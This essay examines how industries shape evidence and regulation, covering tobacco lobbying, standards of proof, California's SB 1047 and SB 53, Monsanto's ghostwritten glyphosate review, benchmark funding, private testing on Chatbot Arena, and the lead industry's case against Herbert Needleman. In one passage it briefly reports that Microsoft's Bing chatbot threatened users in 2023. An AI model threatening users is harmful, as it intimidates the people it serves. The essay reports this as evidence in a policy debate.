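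The European Union does not appear to have adopted the rule. British American Tobacco (BAT) had more success with a less obvious approach, which *Working the System* (Smith, Fooks and colleagues, 2010) traces through 714 company documents. From the mid-1990s, BAT wanted EU law to require a formal risk assessment and a cost-benefit comparison before any new regulation. Such comparisons can favour companies, because a firm's costs are easier to count than health benefits spread over many people and years, and because firms hold much of the information about costs. A 1995 document quoted in Bero's chapter shows BAT's intent. Its managers believed that strict rules of this kind would "remove the possibility of introducing public smoking restrictions" based on claims about risk. BAT's campaign, which drew in chemical, drug and oil companies, contributed to changes in the EU treaty of 1997.

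Tobacco companies were sometimes right about the details. Bero reports that the EPA revised its assessment of second-hand smoke in response to valid criticisms. The revisions improved the report, though the volume of the industry's comments probably delayed it.

### Why no standard of proof is neutral

Richard Rudner's comparison of drugs and belt buckles showed that the right amount of proof depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be, so science alone cannot supply one correct standard. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey objected in 1956 that scientists don't have to choose a standard, since they can report a probability and let officials decide. Rudner had already answered that a scientist who reports a probability of 10 per cent has to accept that 10 per cent is the right figure, and needs enough evidence for that too.

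In 2000 the philosopher Heather Douglas argued that the choice can arise even earlier, when scientists describe their data. Her main example was a study of rats that had eaten dioxin, a toxic industrial by-product. Pathologists examined the same liver slides three times between 1978 and 1990 and counted different numbers of tumours. Calling a borderline slide cancerous risks needless regulation, while calling it harmless risks leaving people exposed. AI testers make a similar choice when they decide whether a model's ambiguous answer was a lie or a mistake. Douglas accepts that the consequences of an error should affect how much evidence scientists require, but she does not treat those consequences as evidence.

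### A rule for deciding when to act

If a measure costs *C* and would remove a harm *H*, and the probability of the harm is *p*, the measure is worth taking when the expected harm exceeds the cost:

p × H > C, or p > C/H

Suppose a security rule would cost AI developers $50 million and prevent a cyberattack that would do $10 billion of damage (both figures are invented). The rule is worth adopting if the probability of the attack is above 0.5 per cent. Somebody who insists on 95 per cent certainty treats the rule as if it cost $9.5 billion. If the rule would stop the attack only half the time, the threshold rises to 1 per cent.

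The same arithmetic shows when collecting evidence first is worthwhile. If the probability is 0.4 per cent, the expected loss is $40 million, so the $50 million security rule is not worth its cost. But if a reporting requirement would reveal in time whether the attack was coming, the government would have only a 0.4 per cent chance of needing the security rule. The rule's expected cost would then be $0.2 million, and the information would be worth up to $39.8 million. If the reports had only a 10 per cent chance of revealing the truth, they would be worth about $4 million. Uncertainty can therefore be a reason to reject an expensive restriction and adopt a cheap reporting rule instead.

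Applying the rule requires an estimate of *p*, and nobody has a reliable one for the most serious AI risks. The median estimates of extinction risk from the AI experts and the experienced forecasters in the 2022 tournament fell on either side of 1 per cent, so the two groups would give opposite advice about a measure with that threshold. The rule also works badly when *H* is enormous, because the threshold then falls almost to zero and nearly any measure seems justified. *C* may be just as uncertain as *p*, particularly if restrictions could themselves increase the danger, as Narayanan and Kapoor believe.

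The precautionary principle doesn't require a numerical estimate. Smith and colleagues describe it as a call to prevent severe or irreversible harm where there are reasonable grounds to expect it, even without scientific consensus. But people can disagree about what counts as reasonable grounds, and so about how much proof to require before acting. The formula is still a useful check on consistency because anyone who rejects a measure can say whether they dispute its cost, or the size or probability of the harm. They may also reply, as Narayanan and Kapoor would, that the probability is too uncertain to use.

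### SB 1047 and the case for waiting

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill to prevent catastrophes involving advanced AI. It would have required developers to submit safety plans to the state attorney general and be able to turn off models under their control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The attorney general could have held developers liable if those models caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

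Five days before the governor's decision, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2024), in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, set out an argument with two premises and a conclusion:

1. Scientists have only a limited understanding of AI risks.
2. Major legislation passed without a clear understanding of the risks may do more harm than good.
3. The evidence should therefore meet a "high evidentiary standard" before policymakers adopt "highly committal" policy.

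They wanted researchers to measure marginal risk, the risk an AI system adds beyond what people could already do without it, for example with a search engine. They also called for more transparency, early-warning systems and a blueprint matching possible developments to policy responses.

Doing nothing can also cause more harm than good, so a high standard of proof makes sense only if a bad law would be worse, or harder to undo, than a missed danger. Bommasani and colleagues may well believe this, but they do not argue for it. They also do not define "highly committal," so a reader cannot tell whether the term covers SB 1047.

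Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he wrote that a California-only approach might be warranted but "must be based on empirical evidence and science". He also said that the state could not afford to wait for a major catastrophe. His main objection was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous. That objection is about which models to regulate, not whether regulation must wait for proof of harm. But Newsom also asked for an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI without saying what result would have persuaded him to sign. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, replied in a California State Senate press release that leading AI experts had helped to craft it. Their involvement is a reason to take the bill seriously, but it doesn't show how much evidence they had.

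Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, took a harder line that December. In *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst* (2024), he argued that governments should depart from existing rules only once they understand AI's marginal risks, which he thought were still largely hypothetical. He said leading academics had proposed this approach but didn't mention the transparency measures that Bommasani and colleagues wanted alongside it.

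Casado also defined marginal risk more narrowly than Bommasani and colleagues did, as a new class of risk that requires a fundamental change in policy. If AI doubled the amount of online fraud, they would count the increase as marginal risk, but Casado might not, because fraud is an old problem.

His best evidence is the record of false alarms. Many people had called OpenAI's GPT-2 too dangerous to release, yet far more powerful models had since been in use for years with what he considered minimal effects on security. That record is a good reason to discount vague warnings, but it is weaker evidence about models that came after his essay, because they could do things the earlier ones could not.

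### The case for rules that produce evidence

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, agree that policymakers need evidence, but doubt that enough of it will appear if they wait. Their argument runs as follows:

1. The existing evidence is biased. Developers disclose selectively, some harms are hard to measure, and an unprecedented disaster leaves no record until it happens.
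2. Without a legal duty, developers have little reason to record or publish evidence of danger.
3. Process regulation, which governs how developers work and what they document, usually costs much less than substantive regulation, which limits what they may do with their systems.
4. Ignorance can therefore justify delaying substantive regulation, but it is a reason to adopt process regulation now.

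They support the first premise with the case of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which threatened some users in February 2023. Microsoft never published a report explaining what went wrong. For the second, they quote legal advice that warns companies against putting dangers in writing, because an opposing lawyer could use the documents in court. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) finds a similar problem in lawsuits, where people who challenge AI systems often fail before trial because they need evidence to get access to a company's records and need the records to get that evidence.

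The earlier arithmetic supports the conclusion if the process rules impose little burden and are informative. Casper and colleagues assume this too quickly. They call the downside of requiring developers to register large models with the government "practically negligible" compared with the long list of risks from AI. But registration wouldn't remove all those risks, so its downside should be compared with the harm it would prevent, which they do not estimate.

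Bommasani and colleagues can reply that even a reporting rule is easy to design badly. They note that current policies decide which models to cover by the computing power used in training, with no solid evidence for the chosen thresholds. Casper and colleagues concede that computing power is a poor proxy for danger, but argue that governments can't yet test models well enough to use anything better. In response to the worry that reporting rules will lead to stricter ones, they say this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers, which is how evidence-based policy should work. Developers might still fear that officials will misread the reports, but the way to address that is to have clear reports and competent officials.

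The two groups' positions are closer than their papers' titles suggest. Bommasani and colleagues say transparency requirements would help researchers analyse risks, and a registry of capable models might improve transparency. Casper and colleagues want governments to require such measures now, while Bommasani and colleagues want more study of which developers to cover and what to ask them. Casper and colleagues thank Bommasani and his co-author Dawn Song for discussions. They also criticise five authors of the Bommasani paper for not disclosing industry ties, but the lack of disclosure doesn't affect whether the paper's premises are true.

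Much of the disagreement about SB 1047 depends on which kind of regulation it was. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz read it mostly as a duty to have, publish and follow a safety policy, which would make it largely process regulation. But the shutdown requirement and the threat of liability went beyond paperwork, so a person could consistently oppose SB 1047 and support a simpler reporting law.

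Casper and colleagues are least fair when they compare their opponents to earlier industries. They print a line from a 2024 letter against SB 1047 beside remarks by a 1965 witness on tobacco and a 1990 opponent of climate action, and invite readers to guess which is which. This shows only that the statements resemble each other. They also quote Newsom's demand for evidence but leave out his statement that a California-only approach might be warranted.

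### From the veto to SB 53

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), the expert report that Newsom commissioned after the veto, appeared in June 2025. According to the Office of the Governor of California (2025), it took account of public comments on a draft released in March. The report adopts the motto "trust but verify" and draws on historical analysis, modelling and simulations as well as empirical research. This range of evidence matters because a standard that accepted only observed harm would exclude every danger that has not happened yet. *California Unveils Landmark AI Policy Blueprint*, a summary by the law firm Fisher Phillips, lists the report's ways of generating evidence, including third-party audits and the reporting of harmful events.

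Fei-Fei Li, one of Bommasani's co-authors, helped lead the report. Bommasani and many of the same colleagues also recommended in July 2025 that governments require major AI companies to disclose more about their safety practices. These are signs of sincerity, since people who only wanted delay would have little reason to help design rules that produce the missing evidence.

In September 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. It does not require developers to be able to shut their models down. Like SB 1047, it uses computing power to decide which models to cover, although Newsom had objected a year earlier to singling out the largest models. A charitable explanation is that a cruder way of choosing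 models may be acceptable in a reporting law, which burdens developers less than the earlier bill would have. With SB 53, California chose to act before the evidence was complete, but that doesn't show that Casper and colleagues were right about how useful the information would be.

### Four signs that separate the tactic from the request

A sincere critic can usually say what evidence would be enough to justify acting. An article in Transformer suggests if-then commitments, in which a company or government agrees in advance that certain safeguards must follow if a model shows a certain dangerous ability. Critics who expect the ability never to appear lose little by agreeing, apart from the cost of regular tests. But naming a standard isn't enough to show sincerity, since Philip Morris named a precise one, a relative risk of 2. It's also necessary to ask whether a real danger could meet the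 standard.

Another sign is that critics change their standard of proof after somebody meets it. Legg and colleagues quote a complaint that companies demand human evidence when a chemical causes cancer in animals, and animal evidence when it causes cancer in humans. A critic of AI safety research might similarly dismiss laboratory tests as artificial and then dismiss real incidents as anecdotes. Honest scientists also raise their standards, but they can normally point to a newly discovered flaw that explains why.

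The same standard of proof should also apply to claims that people want to be true. Bero notes that Philip Morris helped to promote American data-access and data-quality laws that applied only to government-funded research, so industry studies were not subject to the same scrutiny.

Finally, a person who says evidence is lacking should support collecting it. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 public comments on 40 US government proposals and requests for information about AI. Businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters, after allowing for comment length. This counts against the idea that companies are overwhelming regulators with technical studies, at least through public comments. The finding is weak evidence of bad faith because the researchers counted citations and did not check whether the same businesses were demanding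 more proof from others.

The table applies the four signs to Casado's case for waiting and to Casper and colleagues' case for process regulation.

| Question | Casado | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Do they say what evidence would be enough? | No. He asks for a "reasonable understanding" of marginal risk | Partly. They explain why process rules need little proof, but not what finding would make the rules unnecessary |
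| Do they keep to the standard? | One essay cannot show this | One paper cannot show this |
| Do they apply it to claims they like? | No. He calls AI "tremendously safe" on the strength of a few examples | No. They call the cost of registration negligible without estimating its benefit |
| Do they support collecting the evidence? | Partly. He wants research, but proposes no duty to share data | Yes. This is their main proposal |

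Casado's essay shows more of the signs, and his firm invests in AI companies. But he wrote under his own name, and Fortune (2024) quotes him as saying, "I'm a venture capitalist, so clearly I've got a bias". Philip Morris worked hard to hide the same kind of interest, so Casado's argument only resembles the tobacco campaign. A useful response would be to ask him how much marginal risk would change his mind. Casper and colleagues should face the same question about their own proposal, though they want developers to produce records that could show that the risks are smaller than they fear.

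## Influence over journals, conferences and leaderboards

Officials who ask for evidence usually want findings that someone other than the company has checked. Journals, conferences and leaderboards provide that check, so a company that can influence them can make its own claims look independently checked. A captured venue is a journal, conference, leaderboard or standards body where an interested party can steer decisions, such as which papers to accept, how to rank AI models, what authors must disclose and when to correct a mistake.

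Capture is more likely if a company pays or appoints the people who decide which papers to accept, or if the venue treats equally good papers differently depending on whether they help the company. Outsiders can often check who pays the editors, but they rarely see the rejected papers. Sponsorship alone isn't capture, since a company can pay for a conference's rooms without any say over its papers. Industry may also be prominent at a venue because it employs most of the experts. For example, a fair toxicology journal will publish many papers by company scientists, because chemical companies do much of the testing.

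### The 2000 review of glyphosate

In 2000 the journal *Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology* published a safety review of glyphosate, the active ingredient in Monsanto's weedkiller Roundup. The listed authors were Gary Williams, a pathologist at New York Medical College, and the toxicologists Robert Kroes and Ian Munro, none of whom worked for Monsanto. They concluded that Roundup "does not pose a health risk to humans" and thanked Monsanto's scientists for their support.

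A lawsuit over Roundup and non-Hodgkin's lymphoma made internal Monsanto emails public in 2017. In one from 2015, the Monsanto scientist William Heydens suggested saving money on a new paper by having employees write it, while outside scientists would "edit & sign their names so to speak". He added that Monsanto had handled a 2000 review that way. The New Lede's *Citing "serious ethical concerns," journal retracts key Monsanto Roundup safety study* (2025) quotes a May 2000 email in which a Monsanto government affairs official thanked seven employees for three years of work that included "writing" and "relationship building with the papers' authors". She said the company planned to use the review to defend Roundup around the world.

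The emails document Monsanto's intent to use the review to protect its product and are strong evidence that its employees helped write it, but they don't show who wrote which parts. New York Medical College said in 2017 that it had found no evidence that Williams broke its rule against signing ghostwritten papers. Bayer, which bought Monsanto in 2018, says the acknowledgements described the company's role properly. But thanking people for scientific support doesn't tell readers that they helped write the paper.

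By then the review was influential. In Undark's *The Impact of a Ghostwritten Paper on the Fate of Glyphosate* (2025), Alexander Kaurov and Naomi Oreskes report that it ranked in the top 0.1 per cent of glyphosate papers by citations. Health agencies in the United States and New Zealand cited it without caveats even after the emails came out. Some Wikipedia editors tried to mention its origins, but more senior editors removed the notes and defended citing the review because a peer-reviewed journal had published it and never retracted it.

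The journal hadn't retracted the glyphosate review earlier partly because nobody had asked the right person. Martin van den Berg, one of its two editors-in-chief, told Retraction Watch that the first complaint to reach him came in July 2025 from Kaurov and Oreskes, neither of whom is a toxicologist (*Glyphosate safety article retracted eight years after Monsanto ghostwriting revealed in court*, 2025). According to AgFunderNews' *Landmark glyphosate paper retracted in random reckoning for a scientific relic*, they were studying ghostwriting in general, had picked the review at random, and assumed that others had already requested a retraction. The editors investigated for a month, and the journal retracted the review in late November.

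Peer review was unlikely to catch the problem. Referees judge whether a manuscript's conclusions follow from its evidence, and they don't see the emails that show who drafted it. They also couldn't easily check the conclusion about cancer, because it rested on unpublished Monsanto studies. The Stanford professor John Ioannidis told AFP that there are probably many similar papers, but they are very hard to find without going deep into litigation.

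### Whether the journal should have retracted it

Sixty-six researchers want the journal to reverse its retraction of a glyphosate safety review by Williams, Kroes and Munro. In *Retraction of the Landmark Glyphosate Safety Publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro*, Borgert, Abdollahi and colleagues (2026) argue that withdrawing a paper without showing a scientific flaw is censorship. Van den Berg had criticised the review for ignoring other studies. Borgert and colleagues reply that the unpublished studies among these belonged to Monsanto's competitors, that the review disclosed their omission, and that later reviews with access to them reached similar conclusions.

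This is a reasonable defence of the review's conclusion, though one of those later reviews is in dispute. Retraction Watch reports in *Publisher investigating two more papers on glyphosate safety over ghostwriting claims* (2026) that its publisher, Taylor & Francis, is investigating a 2015 paper led by Helmut Greim and a 2013 paper by Larry Kier and David Kirkland. Kirkland denies that anyone ghostwrote the 2013 paper, and one of Greim's co-authors stands by the 2015 paper, which openly listed a Monsanto employee as an author. Greim signed the editorial against the retraction. So did Peter Boogaard, the editor-in-chief of the journal that published both papers, so it helps that the publisher's ethics team is handling the investigation.

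Borgert and colleagues are less convincing when they say that the only evidence of ghostwriting is a set of emails from 2015, because they leave out the email from May 2000. A correction naming the Monsanto writers might have been enough if the authors could have explained who did what, but Kroes and Munro had died, and Williams did not answer the editor. A review depends heavily on its authors' judgement about which studies to trust, and the journal could no longer tell readers whose judgement it was. That makes the retraction defensible even if every sentence in the review was accurate.

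The critics have interests too. Borgert and colleagues point out that the Rockefeller Family Fund, which they link to litigation campaigns against industry, paid for Kaurov and Oreskes' research. Jason MacLean, who joined Kaurov and Oreskes in asking for the two newer retractions, has been an expert witness for people suing over glyphosate. These ties are a reason to read the emails instead of relying on the critics' summary of them.

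The retraction doesn't show that glyphosate causes cancer. The World Health Organization's cancer agency called glyphosate "probably carcinogenic" in 2015, while the EPA considers it unlikely to cause cancer. *Glyphosate Still Probably Doesn't Cause Cancer* (Health Nerd, November 2026) reviewed three new US government documents and found little support for a link. The EPA says it never relied on the 2000 review. However, Mother Jones' *EPA Relied on Roundup Study After Learning Monsanto Was a "Ghost Writer"* (2026) reports a memo showing that the agency had believed for nearly a decade that Monsanto ghostwrote the 2013 paper, and kept using it without telling the public. US officials have since expanded their review of glyphosate (Gillam, *EPA and HHS Teaming Up on Expanded Review of Glyphosate Weedkiller Safety*, 2026).

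Monsanto didn't need a captured journal to publish its ghostwritten glyphosate review, because an honest editor could have accepted the manuscript without knowing who wrote it. There are separate reasons to worry about the journal that published it. Kaurov and Oreskes cite an analysis of the journal's papers on tobacco and nicotine from January 2013 to June 2015, which found that 96 per cent had authors with tobacco industry ties and that none reached a negative conclusion. Disinformation Chronicle's *Monsanto's Ghostwriting to Influence Science and Media* reports that the Tobacco Institute paid Gio Gori $30,077 in 1991 to write a paper that the journal published. Gori edited the journal from 2002 to 2009, after the glyphosate review appeared.

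The 96 per cent figure could mean that independent researchers sent their papers elsewhere. The complete lack of negative conclusions is more worrying, but only the journal's records of rejected papers could show whether its editors were favouring tobacco. The journal has since changed editors and now refuses manuscripts supported by tobacco companies.

### Missing disclosures in AI research

No court has opened AI companies' files in this way, but outsiders can check whether authors disclose company money. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found more than a thousand people listed on Meta's research blog as recipients of its funding or fellowships. They searched OpenAlex, a large index of scholarly work, and found only 472 publications by independent academics that acknowledged money from Facebook or Meta.

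These figures only suggest a problem, because one counts people and the other counts papers. A funded student may publish nothing, and a professor may publish ten papers from one grant. The index may also miss acknowledgements, and some recipients may have had no reason to mention Meta in work it did not fund. On the other hand, the blog lists only winners of open competitions, so it leaves out informal grants. A better test would be to find papers by the thousand people listed that discuss Meta's products and date from the years around each award, and then read the disclosures.

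Bak-Coleman and colleagues also found papers whose authors acknowledged company funding and then declared no competing interests. In several cases, academics with substantial funding from a company had edited or reviewed research relevant to that company. This is closer to capture than a missing disclosure, because editors and reviewers decide what gets published. Bak-Coleman and colleagues don't say how many such cases they found, and they blame lax norms rather than deliberate concealment. Their suggestions include a conflict-of-interest database shared between journals, so that editors wouldn't have to rely on each author's memory.

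Disclosure can also be too vague to help. When Bommasani and colleagues published their call for evidence-based AI policy, five of the 17 authors listed only their university posts, although they had company roles too. Casper and colleagues identify these as a vice-presidency at Meta and co-founding roles at World Labs, Together.ai, Databricks, Anyscale and :probabl. In October 2024 the article gained a note that "several authors have unlisted affiliations" and that the views were personal. The note doesn't name the authors or the companies, so a policymaker would have to look them up.

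Casper and colleagues go too far in calling the ties "conveniently hidden". People who followed the field could easily have known about them, and academics often list only the post they are writing from. Naming the companies would have taken one more sentence, but nothing shows that leaving them out was meant to mislead.

### Companies at AI conferences

AI researchers publish much of their work at conferences, which choose papers through peer review as journals do. According to Casper and colleagues, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organisations with the most accepted papers at the 2023 meeting of NeurIPS, one of the largest conferences. Technology companies also sponsor NeurIPS. Casper and colleagues quote Abdalla and Abdalla, who alluded to the 2019 meeting when they asked readers to imagine a health policy conference funded largely by tobacco companies.

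The comparison is a fair way to explain why the money makes people uneasy, but it exaggerates what is known. Large companies employ many AI researchers, so even a fair conference would accept many of their papers. NeurIPS reviewers also normally judge papers without seeing the authors' names, although they can sometimes guess them. To find out whether sponsors get special treatment, somebody would have to compare the acceptance rates of sponsors' papers and other papers with the same review scores.

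In 2025 NeurIPS accepted *The Leaderboard Illusion*, which criticises a ranking system for favouring Meta, Google, OpenAI and Amazon. Its acceptance is weak evidence against industry capture of the conference. The abstract on the conference's website attributes the most extreme conduct to "one provider", whereas an earlier version named Meta. Authors often soften their wording during review, so the change isn't evidence of pressure from a sponsor.

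### Who paid for FrontierMath

In November 2024, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, introduced FrontierMath, a benchmark that compares AI models on a fixed set of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems. OpenAI had paid for it, but Epoch did not say so until 20 December, the day OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25 per cent. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about the funding. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and their solutions.

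Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, said the following month that its agreement with OpenAI had prevented earlier disclosure and that Epoch should have negotiated harder for transparency. He said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems. Epoch then published more details of the arrangement, including a plan to withhold from OpenAI the solutions to 50 of the 300 problems.

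The late disclosure is documented, but it doesn't show that OpenAI trained on the problems or influenced Epoch's results. Withholding solutions was a useful change because it lets Epoch look for signs of cheating. If a model did much better on the 250 problems whose solutions OpenAI had than on the other 50, that would suggest a leak. The test would be weak, though, because for a model with a true score of 25 per cent, the gap would have to be about 13 percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation.

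A benchmark's problems have to stay secret so that developers can't train on them, but secrecy also stops readers from checking it. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) uses the term "private evaluators" for organisations that hide some or all of their testing process. Readers have to trust such an organisation more than they would trust the publisher of an open test, so they need to know who funds it and who has seen the problems.

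### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard created in 2023, ranks AI models by popular vote. A user types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The operators convert the votes into scores using the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method for estimating the strength of competitors who have not all met each other. On the usual scale, the expected chance that model A beats model B is:

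1 ÷ (1 + 10^((B's score − A's score) ÷ 400))

Two models with equal scores should each win half the time, and a 17-point lead raises a model's chance of winning to about 52 per cent.

The original version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data on 2 million of these contests and 243 models. It found that some developers were testing many unreleased variants under false names and could choose which score to make public. Meta had 27 private variants on the main leaderboard in the month before it released its Llama 4 models, and 16 more on the leaderboard for images. Google had 10 between January and March 2025, and academic laboratories had none.

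The paper states that many of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. To see how much private testing could help, they secretly entered the same Cohere model twice. One copy scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four models from other developers between them. Two different versions of a larger model, which they also entered, scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between.

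LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the two identical models' margins of error overlap, so the difference between their scores is ordinary noise. This is correct but doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer that can see several scores and publish only the highest benefits from that noise.

### Why the best of 27 scores looks too good

Suppose a developer enters 27 equally good variants. Each one's score will differ from its true level by chance, and the standard error measures the typical size of that difference. A single variant has about a 2 per cent chance of scoring at least two standard errors too high, but with 27 variants there is a 46 per cent chance that at least one will. On average, the highest of the 27 scores will be about two standard errors above the variant's true level.

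The standard error depends on the number of votes. After 1,000 votes, an evenly matched model's win rate has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. Each percentage point is worth about 7 points on the leaderboard, so its score has a standard error of about 11 points. Three times as many votes reduce this to about 6. Ignoring ties and uncertainty about the opponents' strength, choosing the best variant should add roughly this much:

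| Equally good variants | Average excess, in standard errors | After 1,000 votes each | After 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 points | 0 points |
| 2 | 0.6 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 1.5 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 2.0 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 2.2 | 25 points | 14 points |

LMArena estimates that testing 50 variants with 3,000 votes adds about 11 points, close to the 14 in the table. Singh and colleagues report much larger gains from a simulation, but their figures are inconsistent. Testing more variants should increase the gain, yet 10 variants add about 100 points in one place and 20 add about 50 in another. *Feedback on Figure 7*, an unsigned technical note, objects that the simulation mixes up chance with real differences between variants. If some variants really are better, a leaderboard that identifies the best one is working as intended.

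That is a good objection to the size of the claimed effect, but it doesn't settle whether the practice is fair. A developer with 27 entries can find the variant that Arena voters like most, while a rival with one entry has to guess which variant they will prefer. The winning variant may also be better only at pleasing those voters. Singh and colleagues note that the leaderboard did not guarantee that customers could use the version it ranked.

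LMArena also says that the effect of chance vanishes as new votes arrive, which is eventually true. Suppose a developer picks the best of 27 equally good variants after 2,000 votes each, the number LMArena then required before announcing a score. The chosen variant will start about 16 points too high. After another 2,000 votes it will still be about 8 points too high, because the lucky early votes make up half the total. By then, journalists may already have reported the launch-day ranking.

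LMArena denies giving anyone special treatment. It says any developer can test as many variants as its capacity allows, that it published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024, and that it had helped Cohere test nine of them since the start of 2025. But it promised to state explicitly that every developer may test multiple variants, which suggests the policy had not been clear. The documented unequal use of private testing could have come from favouritism, or from large companies having more models and knowing whom to ask.

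Another dispute was mostly about definitions. LMArena accused Singh and colleagues of saying that open models received only 8.8 per cent of the votes, when its own statistics put the share at 40.9 per cent. The paper gives 8.9 per cent for fully open-source models and a separate 29.7 per cent for models whose parameters anyone can download. Together these make 38.6 per cent, which is close to LMArena's figure.

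Singh and colleagues wanted the operators to publish every private score permanently and limit each developer to perhaps three private variants at a time. LMArena offered only to label a score "provisional" until the model had received 2,000 new votes after release, and only if the developer had tested more than 10 variants in parallel. Under that rule, Meta's 27 variants would trigger the label but Google's 10 would not, and readers still would not see what the other variants scored.

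### Checks that outsiders can run

Several of these problems came to light without inside access, so other people can repeat the methods:

- Find out who pays for the venue, who appoints its editors or operators, and whether a sponsor has seen the test questions. The same check applies to a workshop or benchmark funded by a foundation that worries about AI catastrophe.
- Take a developer's public list of grant winners and compare it with the disclosures in their papers, and with the names of editors who handle research on its products.
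- Compare a journal's conclusions on one narrow question with those of other journals. A large difference is a reason to look at how it chooses papers and reviewers.
- Report a documented problem to the editor and time the response. Kaurov and Oreskes needed only a letter, which anybody could have sent in 2017.
- Enter the same model on a leaderboard twice, as the Cohere researchers did, to measure how much scores vary by chance.
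- Save a leaderboard's scores on the day each model launches, and later calculate a new score from only the votes cast since. One model may fall by chance. But if a dozen privately tested models fall by an average of 16 points while models without private tests hold steady, their developers were probably publishing their luckiest scores.

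## Attacks on researchers and paid publicity

After a journal publishes research that a company dislikes, the company can attack the researcher or pay people to spread a message that suits it better. Neither is suspicious in itself, since scientists routinely criticise one another and charities also pay for publicity.

Criticism of a study is about its data, methods or conclusions, and the researcher can answer it with a reanalysis or a correction. Scrutiny of a researcher's interests is about who pays them and what they could gain, and full disclosure normally answers it. Harassment is meant to make speaking harder by burdening the researcher with legal fees, lost time or a damaged reputation. It can work even on a researcher with a perfect answer, because giving that answer can take so much time and money.

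### Herbert Needleman and the lead industry

In the 1970s Herbert Needleman, an American paediatrician and child psychiatrist, used children's baby teeth to measure their past exposure to lead. In 1979 he and his colleagues reported that children with more lead in their teeth scored lower on tests of intelligence, language and attention, although none showed signs of lead poisoning. Sklaroff (1994), in *Health Column*, credits the study with bringing about stricter federal limits on children's exposure.

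About six months later, an industry body, the International Lead Zinc Research Organization, asked Needleman for his data. In *Salem Comes to the National Institutes of Health* (1992), he says he refused because he had seen industry technicians distort good data, though he shared the data from his study with other scientists. His reason is understandable, but refusing to show data to critics would count against a company, so it should count a little against him too.

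The psychologist Claire Ernhart published a critique of the study in 1981. She took grants from the lead-zinc organisation and testified for the industry only later, so the grants can't easily explain the critique. The EPA at first accepted neither side's results, but it endorsed Needleman's conclusions in 1986 after he reanalysed his data.

In 1990 the Department of Justice asked Needleman to help with a lawsuit against three companies over lead pollution in Midvale, Utah. Ernhart and another psychologist, Sandra Scarr, were witnesses for the defence and spent two days examining his raw data. The case settled for $63 million. Needleman then found out that the two psychologists had written a long document accusing him of unscientific behaviour, and that a lawyer at Hunton and Williams had sent it to the National Institutes of Health. The firm had represented DuPont and the Ethyl Corporation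 in disputes over leaded petrol.

The psychologists accused Needleman of failing to allow for other influences on intelligence, choosing his cases in a biased way, and running so many tests that some would give positive results by chance. In Education Week (1992), Ernhart complained that Needleman had left about 100 children out of his final results. These are ordinary scientific objections. Newsweek reported in 1991 that his critics didn't suspect him of faking data. It also quoted a government fraud investigator who found it hard to believe there was misconduct when the dispute was about which statistical model to use.

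A preliminary panel at the University of Pittsburgh, where Needleman worked, found no evidence of fraud but said it could not rule out misrepresentation. The university planned a full private investigation, but Needleman wanted it held in public. The faculty voted unanimously to support him, almost 400 scientists signed a petition, and he filed a complaint in federal court. The university relented and held the first open hearing of this kind in its history.

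At the two-day hearing, Needleman questioned his accusers himself. To answer the charge of biased selection, he presented computer code that excluded children with head injuries, past lead poisoning or a second language at home. The code appeared 24 times in the printouts Ernhart had examined, but she did not recall seeing it. It shows that the computer applied the same rules to everyone, which makes it hard to argue that Needleman picked children one by one. It does not prove his further claim that he chose the rules before the study began. Scarr agreed with the chairman that she had grounds for suspicion but no specific charge of misconduct. Ernhart refused to say who was paying her legal bills.

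In May 1992 the hearing board unanimously found no evidence of misconduct. According to the federal Office of Research Integrity's *ORI Annual Report 1994* (1995), the office accepted the university's conclusion, and a court dismissed Needleman's complaint about the investigation's procedures. But the critics were partly right. Sklaroff reports that the office found Needleman had misdescribed his methods in journal articles and published inaccurate graphs, and told him to correct them.

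The errors did not undermine Needleman's main finding. LEAD Action News' *Lead Industry Accusations Don't Hold Water* (1994) notes that more than a dozen researchers had since documented harm from lead at lower and lower levels. The article comes from an advocacy group he founded, but it also quotes the National Academy of Sciences, which had reached the same conclusion the year before.

Records document the witnesses' ties to industry and the law firm's role, but no known record shows that a lead company ordered the complaint against Needleman to silence him. *Of whistleblowers, investigators, and judges* presents the other side's objection that Needleman answered the people investigating him with sarcasm and innuendo about a conspiracy with industry. Pointing to a critic's funding doesn't answer a question about statistics, but Needleman had also answered the statistical questions.

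Clearing a researcher also doesn't prove that the complaint was malicious. Goodman reports in *Scientists Exonerated By ORI Report Lingering Wounds* that about 70 per cent of the misconduct cases that reached the federal office ended with the scientist cleared. But even a failed charge can disrupt a scientist's work. Needleman said he had "no original ideas" while his case was pending.

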